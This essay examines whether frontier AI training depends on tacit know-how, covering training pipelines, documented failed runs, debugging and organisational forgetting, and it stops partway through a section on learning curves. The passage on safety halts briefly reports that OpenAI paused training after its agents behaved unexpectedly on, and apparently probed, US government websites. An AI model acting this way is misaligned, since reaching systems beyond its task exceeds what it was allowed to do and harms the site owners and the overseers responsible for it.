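# Know-how in training frontier AI models: how it is built, lost and passed on

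## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. A frontier model is among the most capable available at its time. Making one takes data, money and compute, which means both the calculation used in training and the chips that perform it. Many people in the field say it also takes know-how that a team gains only by training models and loses when it stops.

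The claim is plausible because the companies with the most chips and money do not reliably have the best models. Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released a weak Llama 4 in 2025. OpenAI had been training language models for years, yet its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a 2025 interview on the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, that the company had spent half a year "building that muscle of pre-training", the first and usually largest stage of training. Missing know-how would explain both episodes, but so would bad data, poor management or a wrong technical bet. The claim therefore has to be broken into parts before anyone can test it.

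### From raw text to finished model

Training starts with data. A team gathers text from the web, code repositories and other sources, filters it, and decides how much of each kind the model will see. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, follows one model, SmolLM3, through the whole process. SmolLM3 is tiny by frontier standards, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the main stages are the same. Its initial training mix was roughly 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Such proportions are hard to choose by intuition. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training data.

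So the team runs trials called ablations, in which it changes one thing, trains briefly, and compares the result with an unchanged version. Published advice recommended that code make up 25% of the training data. When Hugging Face tried that, scores on English tests fell, and the team settled on 10%. Each of its main data trials used 50 or 100 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 11 trillion for the full training run. Frontier developers also build a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large trial models, and extrapolate from it to predict how a design will behave at full size. Chen told Core Memory that exploratory research at OpenAI takes more compute than training the resulting models.

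The full training run comes next, one continuous attempt that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. SmolLM3 used 384 chips for nearly a month. During a run the team watches the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, along with the speed of the machines and the test scores of intermediate copies of the model. It replaces hardware that fails and decides whether to stop the run when a curve looks odd. It also changes the training data along the way. SmolLM3 got 8 trillion tokens of the general mixture, 2 trillion with better code and mathematics, and a last 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning. The team then trained it on longer and longer texts. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

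Post-training is the rest of the process, and its methods have changed fast. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces them from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT on answers that people had written, then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and finally used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to push InstructGPT towards answers that the second model scored highly. In several frontier recipes of 2026, a lab instead trains separate specialist models in, say, mathematics, coding and tool use. A general "student" model then writes its own answers, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used more than ten specialists for its V4 model. Part of the appeal is that separate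 groups can build the specialists at the same time.

The division of labour follows from how often each stage of training can be improved. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and used to work on post-training at the research institute Ai2, explains the difference in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Pretraining happens in a few big runs a year, and every improvement has to wait for one of them, whereas post-training can improve more or less continuously. Companies can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but Lambert thinks they cannot easily expand the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. Engineers matter as much as researchers here. Chen stressed the "deep engineering practice" of speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips and keeping the arithmetic sound.

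That core group can be very small. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, Meta's flagship of 2024. This suggests that earlier frontier models have become fairly easy to match, and that only a handful of people may hold a lab's knowledge of pretraining.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The flour, water and oven temperature given in a bread recipe are explicit knowledge. Knowing when the dough feels right is tacit knowledge, which a recipe conveys much less well. A baker learns it by handling dough, preferably next to someone who already knows.

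Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons work. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This second definition covers two cases that are important to distinguish, knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been, and knowledge that perhaps cannot be.

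In one situation, nobody has bothered to write the knowledge down. Carrigan's example is Iran's uranium centrifuges, some of which flew apart for reasons the engineers could not see. The technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 times a minute or more. The engineers lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they found this out, but they could pass the lesson on by telling people to wear gloves. Turning unwritten knowledge like this into documents, code or automatic checks is called codification. In the other situation, the expert could not put the knowledge into words even if asked. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for this, "we can know more than we can tell".

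SmolLM3's training gives an example of each kind of knowledge. Shortly after launch, the team replaced the software that feeds text to the chips, and the loss curve began to look noisier. Hugging Face says this "rang a bell". The team traced the noise to its cause because someone remembered a fault they had chased years earlier, in which their code shuffled documents but not the passages inside a batch. They found that the new software was reading each document straight through, so one long, bad file of code could fill a whole batch.

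After a trillion tokens, the team found that the model was underperforming. The team had split the model across pairs of chips, and both chips in a pair were using the same random seed to set their starting values, when each should have had its own. The fix takes a few lines of code, which Hugging Face published, so anyone can now copy it without meeting the people who found the fault.

The team made part of that explicit too when it published the story of the noisy curve. It is hard to say how much would remain unwritten after a team had written up every such story. Documents can pass on experience if it is mostly a long list of faults and fixes. But if it is mostly the ability to guess from an unfamiliar curve where to investigate, someone who has read the list will still be slow to diagnose a new kind of fault.

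### Three claims that can come apart

People who say that frontier training depends on know-how usually mean three things at once: that experience matters beyond compute, that it decays without practice, and that it passes mainly through people. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, riding a bicycle takes practice, but people can still do it after years without riding. People may forget a door code within weeks, but they can easily pass it on in writing.

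Whether experience matters beyond compute is partly a statistical question. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the progress all developers share in a given period, $\nu_j$ is the advantage specific to a company, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. Company effects accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences in score, depending on which models the researchers included. But for the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

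That is the best quantitative evidence against the know-how claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, so any other factor will look small by comparison. We can infer little from it about two rivals with similar compute, which is the case that matters here. Companies with more chips also run more experiments, so some of the effect attributed to compute in the equation may come from practice. The data also cover only released models, so they exclude runs that inexperienced teams botched and abandoned.

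The company effects are also weak evidence for know-how. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these effects include better datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers. The ranking also fits poorly with the claim that practice builds skill. It puts Microsoft at 60 times the efficiency of small developers and DeepSeek at only 2.3 times, although Hugging Face cites DeepSeek as an example of a team that became good through frequent practice. Efficiency also varies about 41-fold between models from the same company, which is hard to reconcile with a stable level of skill. Better evidence would come from comparing teams with similar chips and data but different numbers of past runs. Better results from the teams with more runs would support the claim. A newcomer who matched the leaders at the first attempt, using public recipes, would count heavily against it.

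The best evidence that experience decays would be the same organisation doing comparable work before and after a gap, and doing it worse the second time, for example by repeating old mistakes or failing at a scale it had once managed. A quick return to form would be evidence against decay. Obsolescence is a confounder, because experience also loses value when the technology moves on, even if nobody has forgotten anything. This happens quickly in post-training. Lambert observed on Interconnects that labs have moved on from almost all the standard pieces of the 2022 recipe. A team that mastered that recipe and then stopped work for four years would return far behind, mainly because the methods had changed.

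Restarting work after a break also takes extra time. Lambert's team at Ai2 worked on a post-training project called Tülu 3 from mid-July to late November 2024, and he estimates in Interconnects that a team working on the same problem all year round would have needed about a month less. This is one person's guess about one project, and it combines time lost to lost skill with the time it normally takes to get started.

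Economic theory is fairly clear on how know-how is passed on. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats tacit knowledge as something novices acquire by working alongside experts, so the experts' time is the bottleneck. If that holds for AI, labs with good documents should still struggle until they hire someone who has done the job, and a few hires should visibly change what a lab can do. If outsiders reproduced a model from papers and code alone, that would be evidence against this view.

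Published work already passes on a fair amount of know-how. The Chinese developer Alibaba started its first Qwen models from Llama's published architecture, and Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, started from DeepSeek's, so both inherited years of other people's debugging. Chen tells newcomers that the field is "very shallow" and that three to six months spent reproducing a known result will take them close to its frontier. But Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work, and he said on Interconnects that even a fully detailed recipe is "still hard to modify and study". Documents may turn out to be a good way to pass on existing abilities but a poor way to pass on the ability to develop new ones.

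### Four kinds of stopping

Talk of know-how fading "when a team stops" runs together several situations that would do very different damage.

If a developer ends all training, it could lose know-how in every way at once. The chips go to other uses, the specialists find other jobs, and nobody maintains the training stack, which is the software, data pipelines, tests and procedures the team relied on.

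A developer can also neglect pretraining while post-training continues. From outside, nothing seems to have stopped, because the developer keeps releasing new models, all built on an ageing base model, and its engineers stay busy on the same machines. Only the skills specific to large pretraining runs go unused. Even a healthy lab makes just a few such runs a year, so it can easily skip two or three without anyone deciding to stop.

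A safety halt lasts days or weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause that summer in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, while it tightened security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. A second halt began in late September, after OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and ended on October 1. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Staff remain in place through halts like these, and much of their work during the two-week pause, such as hardening the environments in which models train, gave them practice with the training stack.

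A legal pause could last months or years, and the developer would not control when it ended. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar introduced in September 2026 and that has not become law, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models. It gives no date for that. The sponsors' summary also does not define "advanced", and the definition would strongly affect how much know-how a team keeps. A team still allowed to train small models would keep some of its skills in use. If all training were banned, the team would be in nearly the same position as one that had ended all training, except that it would expect to be called back.

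## What a team learns from running large training runs

How much a team could lose in a pause depends on what it had learned before, and much of that comes from runs that went wrong. The hardest failures to learn from are those in which the chips keep working and the loss keeps falling, but the model still comes out worse than it should.

Labs rarely publish accounts of their failed runs, so several of the best-known stories are second-hand. Three of them come from *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (2026), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's write-up of a conversation with an unnamed person. Anyone can check the mechanisms this person described, but the claims about which company's model had which fault are hearsay.

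### Rounding errors

Each chip in a training run processes its own share of the text and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. The chips then add their gradients together, and every chip receives the total. To save time and memory, engineers often use 16-bit numbers for this, which have low precision.

The common FP16 format keeps ten binary digits for the fraction. The numbers it can represent are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the gap doubles at each power:

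$$\text{gap between } 2^k \text{ and } 2^{k+1} = 2^{k-10}$$

The gap between neighboring FP16 numbers is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, exactly 1 between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 just above 2,048. Suppose a chip starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times in FP16. It counts correctly up to 2,048. The next total should be 2,049, but FP16 has no such number. Because 2,049 is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. The same thing happens at every later addition, so the final total is 2,048 instead of 10,000.

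Patel's notes use this example but mistakenly put the stopping point at 1,024 and the error at a factor of ten. FP16 can represent 1,025, so the count continues past 1,024. In BF16, the other common 16-bit format, the count would stop at 256 because the format has only seven fraction bits. In 32-bit floating point, it would reach about 16.8 million.

A fault like this causes no crash, and it can pass a small test because the sum is exact after a thousand additions but wrong after ten thousand. Real gradients vary in size, and many of the small ones are lost because FP16 drops any contribution smaller than about one four-thousandth of the running total. The error also depends on the order of the additions. If the chips add in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, the numbers in each sum stay similar in size and most of the error goes away. Whether the same line of code is safe can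 therefore depend on how the chips are arranged.

According to Patel's notes, the original GPT-4 run "apparently" started slowly because of a fault of this kind. Engineers can confirm such a suspicion by repeating a few steps with 32-bit totals and comparing the results. Afterwards the team can easily write down the rule to keep running totals in 32 bits. It is harder to write down when to suspect the arithmetic if the only sign is a slightly disappointing curve.

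Reinforcement learning has its own rounding problem, because one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model, and the two may round differently. The model then learns from answers to which the second program assigns slightly different probabilities than the first did. Patel's source said that this mismatch does not matter when a company is only serving users, but matters a great deal for the highest-quality training.

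### Routing that depends on later words

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many smaller networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The simplest rule sends every token to the experts that score highest for it. Some experts then receive far more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the rest are underused. A rule called expert choice avoids this by filling each expert to a fixed limit with the tokens that match it best.

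A language model has to predict each token from the tokens before it, which is a problem when an expert takes only the highest-scoring tokens in a passage. If the expert has room for two, and the first two tokens score 0.6 and 0.7, both get in until a later token scores 0.9 and displaces the first. The calculation at the first token then depends on a later one, so during training the model can pick up hints about the text it is meant to predict. Those hints are missing when it writes an answer for a user, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

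Token dropping also causes this leak. Here the tokens choose their experts, but an expert that is over capacity drops the tokens that match it least, so a later token that matches better can displace an earlier one. According to Patel's notes, this was "apparently" a problem for Google's Gemini 2 Pro, and expert choice is rumoured to be the reason for Llama 4's poor performance.

The training loss does not reveal either leak and may even look too good, because the hints help the model predict. An engineer can test for a leak directly by feeding the model a passage, changing only the last word, and checking that the predictions for earlier positions stay the same. A team that has met the fault once can run this check automatically on every new design. Patel admits to not fully understanding why such a small departure from the rule should do so much harm. The Llama 4 story depends on the harm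 being large, so this is a good reason to treat it with caution.

### One bug with many symptoms

The GPT-4.5 run is better documented because OpenAI staff discussed it publicly in a company talk. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the talk, recounts how the team had several unexplained faults open at once, with seemingly different symptoms. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the option with the fewest votes turned out to be right. It was a bug in torch.sum, the ordinary summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library the run relied on.

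The bug was in PyTorch's sum function, which was surprising because millions of programs use PyTorch. OpenAI had written its own fast code for most operations and used PyTorch's versions only in a few minor cases, so the run used a path through the library that most other users never reach. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and a single fix cleared up all the symptoms.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the talk that the crashes were easy to dismiss because they happened only once every hundred or every thousand steps. The team made a point of not dismissing them. Crashes may not have been the worst problem, since Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also describes silent correctness errors.

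Some of the most experienced people in the field ranked the true cause last in the vote, which complicates the use people often make of this episode to show how much experience matters in training. Investigating rare crashes and patiently reading the code solved the problem, and a manual can prescribe both. Experience may have mattered more in the decision to keep looking, even though restarting after each crash would have kept the run going.

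### Tests that the model has already seen

A faulty test can mislead a team about a sound training run. Developers judge a base model by its loss on text kept out of the training data, called held-out text. Such text is hard to find when the training data include much of the internet. The GPT-4.5 team explained that if the test is too similar to the training data, any change that helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter.

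The team's favourite test was therefore OpenAI's own internal code, which outsiders had never seen. But programmers sometimes paste code from public projects into private ones, and according to a second-hand account, some of the GPT-4.5 test code turned out to have been copied this way.

When a test is contaminated, meaning that passages from it also appear in the training data, the loss on the test falls and the model seems to have improved. This is a particular problem when a team compares models of different sizes, because larger models memorise more, and a contaminated test can make the benefits of scale look bigger than they are. Engineers can search the training data for passages from the test, then score the model again on the passages that don't appear there. This gives the team a cleaner test and a search it can repeat before every run.

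OpenAI still relies on this kind of test. In November 2026 it published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. That code has to stay out of the training data for as long as the company wants to compare old models with new ones.

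### Broken machines and runs that blow up

Hardware failures are easier to notice, and engineers have turned more of what they know about them into software. The machines in a training run work in lockstep, so one dead machine stops all of them. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, gives the rule of thumb that the average time between failures for the whole job is the average for one machine divided by the number of machines. If each machine fails once a year on average, a job on 16,000 of them will stop about 44 times a day.

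Foreman's figures for Meta's Llama 3 roughly match the rule's assumption. That run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. At eight chips to a machine, each of some 2,000 machines failed about 1.4 times a year. Software recovered from 99% of the failures without human help. Only two years earlier, according to their logbook, staff training Meta's OPT-175B on about a thousand chips restarted the run by hand 35 times in two months and replaced more than 100 machines.

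Foreman's own team trains models on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne. One Friday night in May 2026, a job there stopped producing output at step 37, with no error message and no machine that had visibly failed. After 30 minutes without output, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced one machine chosen by guesswork, and restarted the job without human help. The restarted job had reached step 296 when its time on the computer ran out. The team had learned from earlier hangs that a stuck job can keep signaling that it is running, so the watchdog checks for progress instead. For large runs, the team now reserves 522 machines, using 512 and keeping ten spare.

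Some of this knowledge reduces to a formula. A team regularly saves a copy of the model so that a crash costs only the work done since the last save. If a save stalls training for $s$ seconds and crashes come every $M$ seconds on average, the share of time lost with a save every $T$ seconds is roughly

$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2sM}$. For Foreman's 20-billion-parameter model a save took about 24 seconds. With a crash every three hours, the best interval comes out at 12 minutes. A newcomer can look that up. A newcomer might not foresee what happened when engineers tried to avoid the stall by saving in the background: at 512 machines and above, the saves competed with the training traffic on the same network and brought the job down. The team now limits how many machines write at once.

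Deciphr AI's notes on GPT-4.5 show the same kind of learning. Failure rates on a new generation of hardware were high early in the run and fell considerably as the team understood the machines better. Some of that knowledge will lose its value when the next generation of chips arrives.

Sudden jumps in the loss are harder to deal with, because the cause may be a bad machine, bad data, a bug or the design of the model. Foreman's team had an extreme case with an 80-billion-parameter model. The team had used short trials to choose a learning rate (which sets the size of each correction) for several optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into corrections). Runs with three different optimisers collapsed at steps 5, 9 and 14, and one of these attempts used about 6,100 node-hours (hours of a single machine's time). The loss gave no warning because it stayed flat until the end, but the gradients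 had shot up to infinity one step earlier.

Three optimisers were unlikely to all have badly chosen settings, so Foreman concluded that the common cause was 16-bit arithmetic in a model with such wide layers. The remedy was to start with much smaller corrections, cap the size of the gradients, and split the model across the chips differently. In August 2026 the team's list of production runs still showed the 80-billion-parameter run as failed, although two 2-billion runs had finished and two 20-billion runs were making progress.

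According to Foreman, the expensive part is telling a passing fault, which a restart will fix, from a persistent one, which will recur. OpenAI's staff described a similar difficulty with GPT-4.5. One of them compared watching the run's noisy signals to "reading tea leaves", and the team estimated that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. They said that if there had been no false alarms, they would not have been looking closely enough. Stopping the run at every alarm would waste a great deal of compute, but ignoring them all would eventually ruin a model. Knowing which alarms to act on is probably the best candidate for tacit skill in the process, though nobody has published a test of whether veterans are better at it than newcomers with the same dashboards.

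### Judging a design from small trials

Teams use a scaling ladder to catch bad designs before a full-size run. This works only if results from the smallest runs hold for the largest, and often they do not. Foreman's tests of four optimisers are an example. Every model had 2 billion parameters, and only the length of the run and the batch size (the number of text sequences used for each correction) changed.

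| Optimiser | Loss after a 1,000-step trial, batch of 48 | Result with larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.557 (best) | Diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens, batch of 6,144 |
| mano | 3.631 | Lost to AdamW, 2.88 against 2.71, batch of 384 |
| AdamW | 3.801 | Beat mano, batch of 384 |
| SophiaG | 4.719 (worst) | Reached the lowest loss, batch of 6,144 |

Anyone who trusted the short trial would have picked the optimiser that later diverged and rejected the one that did best. The comparison is a little unfair to mano, whose learning rate the team had tuned only for the small batch. This is a typical problem on a ladder. An idea can fail at the next size because it is bad or because its settings need changing, and the loss looks much the same in both cases.

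Other ideas look useless until the model is large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations whose benefits are small or even negative with little compute but grow as compute increases. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments that compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. At about $10^{15}$ operations, the Transformer did as well as an LSTM with 6 times the compute. At $10^{17}$, the advantage was 28 times, and the researchers extrapolated it to 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

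Those two measured gains fit a rule in which the advantage grows with roughly the cube root of compute. Suppose another idea followed the same rule but was half as efficient as the existing design at the smallest size tested. It would break even with 8 times as much compute and be five times as efficient with 1,000 times as much. A lab that tested it only at the smallest size would reject it. Testing at two or three sizes would show how fast it improves relative to the existing design, but each size takes more compute than the last, and a lab has far more ideas than it has compute to test this way. Mark Chen told Core Memory that every month or two he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review and rank about 300 projects, partly to decide who gets compute.

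So a team has to judge which weak results deserve a second, larger trial. Even a well-prepared team can be surprised. OpenAI began preparing GPT-4.5 about a year before training started, did several very large trial runs, and checked that each new feature still helped as the models grew. According to Deciphr AI, it was still surprised by how differently the parts of its work scaled.

Combining the successful changes is also risky. A lab may put dozens of small improvements into one model, each tested in its own trial. Suppose each trial overstates the gain by $b$ and has a random error of typical size $\sigma$. After $n$ changes, the overstatements add up to $nb$, but the random errors partly cancel and reach only about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If $b$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 2%, then after 25 changes the total bias is 25% and the random error is about 10%. The same thing happens within a run when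 a bug pushes every correction slightly the wrong way. Patel's notes therefore describe bias as much worse than variance.

Picking the changes that look helpful in trials can lead a team to overestimate their benefit, even when every trial is fair. If a team tests 40 changes that do nothing, in trials that are off by about 1% in either direction, roughly 20 will look helpful, by 0.8% on average. If it adopts those 20, it will expect a combined gain of about 17% and get nothing. Retesting the 20, or adding them one at a time to a larger model, would expose the mistake. Patel's source stressed the need for a disciplined process here, because changes can also carry small bugs that no single trial is precise enough to catch. Such a process is mostly explicit knowledge, and following it takes patience more than talent, since everyone in the lab wants their improvement in the next model.

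### Is there a short list of failures?

How much of this a team can write down depends on whether large runs fail in a few familiar ways or in new ways at each size. Patel asked the unnamed source which is true, comparing the first possibility to the idea that curing a handful of diseases would more or less cure ageing. The source replied that numerical errors alone can arise in a great many ways, and that new ones will keep appearing as runs grow.

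Larger training runs can cause problems that smaller ones did not. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the same stack as GPT-4, because the run needed more chips than any one cluster had, and the team had to change how it managed the run's state across several clusters. Foreman's 80-billion-parameter model failed in a way that the 2- and 20-billion-parameter models had not.

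There is also a fair amount of evidence on the other side. Patel sorts most of the examples in the notes into just two families, leaks from later words and systematic bias. A general check can catch a fault that nobody has listed. The Aurora watchdog works without identifying why a job is stuck, and the test that changes the last word exposes any leak from later text, whatever caused it. Foreman's team also runs 50 fixed steps after every update to its software and requires the loss, gradients and memory use to match the previous version exactly. The team took in 46 updates in seven weeks, any of which might have changed the results without warning. OpenAI staff estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which suggests that a lab can master the failures at a given size once it has been through them.

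General checks have limits, though. The 50-step comparison can't reveal a fault that was already in the previous version, so it would have missed the torch.sum bug if OpenAI had started out with it. Checks also work best on crashes, hangs and exact mismatches. They are much less useful when a run is slightly worse than it should be and nobody knows exactly how good it should have been.

The short list is therefore a reasonable guide to training at a size a lab has already reached, but a poor one at the frontier. In Foreman's experience, exact comparison tests, spare machines and proper evaluations carried over between systems, while settings for communication between chips and the stability of particular optimisers needed new work for each configuration, machine or software version. The claim that frontier training will always bring new problems still rests on a few runs and the opinions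 of people whose job is to debug them, who see more of the strange failures than of the routine successes.

### Skill and algorithmic progress

These failures show that two teams with the same chips can get quite different models. But not every gain that did not come from more compute is evidence of skill, though recent figures from Anthropic might seem to suggest it is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

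This is good evidence that compute for the final run is not the only thing that matters, and it balances what Mertens and colleagues found, that compute explained most of the performance of top models up to early 2025. Compute is still important. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

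It also does not show that the remainder is tacit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. That definition covers a published equation, a filter for training data and an engineer's knack for spotting bad runs alike. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Pretraining skill cannot explain much of that rise, but later training can. A reinforcement learning method used in later training may be possible to write down, even if good judgement about using it is not.

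Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. A lab's unpublished training recipe may be valuable and hard for rivals to get, but if it exists as code and notes, it is explicit. Only the know-how that a rival would still lack after getting the code and notes would be tacit.

Some skill, however, never appears in measures of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy takes a lot of work as they get faster and as runs spread over more of them. A company might use the same share of its chips' theoretical speed this year as last year while training much bigger models. Outsiders would then see no algorithmic progress in this area and would count the whole gain as growth in compute. Foreman's 20-billion-parameter runs used only about 17% to 22% of the theoretical speed of Aurora's chips. Engineers who doubled that share would double the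 team's effective compute without new chips or algorithms.

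## How unused know-how is lost, and how fast

A lab that has tracked down a rounding error or a hung job once will usually find the next one faster. It can lose that advantage if it then goes a year or two without a large run, because people leave, those who stay get rusty, teams lose their working relationships, and the software falls behind changes in the chips and libraries it depends on.

Nobody has published measurements of how AI labs lose unused know-how, or how fast. Economists have studied forgetting in shipyards, aircraft factories, ambulance companies and pizza shops, and they disagree about how quickly organisations lose what they learned from experience, or whether they lose it at all.

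### People, practice, links and tools

When an engineer leaves, the firm loses whatever they never wrote down or taught to a colleague. Most researchers cannot separate this loss from the skill people lose through lack of practice, because they only have records for the firm as a whole. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records for individual paramedics, covering about 140,000 ambulance call-outs to injured people in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. It measures how long a crew took to reach the patient, treat them and get them to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

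David and Brachet found that an ambulance company's experience kept about 70% of its value from one quarter to the next, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. The quarterly rate was 77% for experience held by paramedics who stayed (35% after a year) and 37% for experience held by those who had left (2% after a year). If a complete novice replaces a typical paramedic, about 62% of the forgetting comes from the departure and the rest from fading skill.

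Experience has only a small effect on how fast an ambulance crew works. A paramedic with 50% more experience was about 40 seconds, or 2%, faster. So even at these high rates of loss, an organisation can lose most of its experience and barely get worse if that experience made little difference.

Paying people to stay does not stop them from getting rusty. The best evidence comes from doctors. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) studies US military physicians, whom the services send on combat deployments almost at random, so whether a doctor had a long gap in ordinary practice had little to do with how good they were. In the first two months after surgeons came back, their patients' readmission rates were 48% higher than before. The surgeons returned to their old standard within six months. Obstetricians took longer, and for up to nine months they performed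 more caesareans than they used to, which the researchers interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgement.

If AI engineers are similar, an engineer returning from a long break might relearn the mechanics of running a job before regaining a sense of when to intervene. This is a guess based on one study of a very different profession. Some of the change in that study may not be forgetting, since a deployment also brings stress and a different kind of medicine.

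Laboratory evidence suggests that people who learn more also forget more. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. The amount a person had learned and the time they had been away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. How quickly they had learned made no difference. Only 31 people produced usable results, and a few hours of learning a mechanical task is very different from a career in engineering.

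A team can also get worse even when nobody leaves and every member stays sharp. Easterby-Smith and Lyles point out that groups can lose collective capabilities, and that organisations can forget why they set up particular systems and routines. In a lab, an engineer who sees a strange loss curve needs to know who wrote the program that feeds in the data, and why somebody once insisted on a check that now looks pointless. People pick up this knowledge by working together on a run, and the team can lose it in a reorganisation.

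Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, had an extreme version of this problem. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* describes a union contract that gave existing workers first claim on better jobs and let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs. One vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. They still worked for Lockheed and probably remembered their old jobs well, but the company had to retrain them for the new ones.

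Unused code can stop working properly as the hardware and software around it change. Low-level code written for one generation of chips may run slowly on the next, or not at all, and a library update can alter a setting that a training run relied on. Foreman's team checks every update as it arrives. A team that ignored updates for a year would face them all at once, and if its results had changed, it would struggle to tell which update was responsible. Held-out tests can also leak onto the web while a team is inactive. A few engineers running small jobs every week could prevent most of this damage, so this kind of loss takes the least effort to avoid.

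### Forgetting versus obsolescence

When a lab returns to training after a gap and its models are worse than its rivals', it may have forgotten some of its know-how, or that know-how may be obsolete. It is hard to tell which from outside. One way to distinguish them is to imagine the old team repeating its last big run on its old machines. If the new model were as good as the original but no longer competitive, the team's know-how would be obsolete. If it were worse than the original, the team would have forgotten something. Code that no longer runs counts as forgotten know-how if its method is still worth using, and as obsolete if not.

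Output figures usually combine the effects of forgetting and of knowledge going out of date. If a team remembers 90% of what it knew, and 70% of that still applies, its useful experience has fallen to 63% of what it was. A researcher who saw only the output could not tell how much of the drop was due to forgetting.

The two losses also overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the damage. David and Brachet note that a firm loses less when experienced people leave if new technology has made their experience less valuable. If all of a lab's experts in the 2022 post-training recipe resigned in 2026, losing their knowledge of that recipe would do the lab little harm, although it might badly miss their general judgement.

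A team whose know-how is out of date can catch up on published methods by reading and by reproducing known results, but reading won't restore a skill that has gone rusty. How fast know-how becomes obsolete also depends on what others in the field are doing, whereas people get rusty even if the field stands still.

### A formula for forgetting

Economists who measure forgetting start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour and material as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve", in which every doubling of total past output cuts the inputs for the next plane by 20%. In this calculation, a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month.

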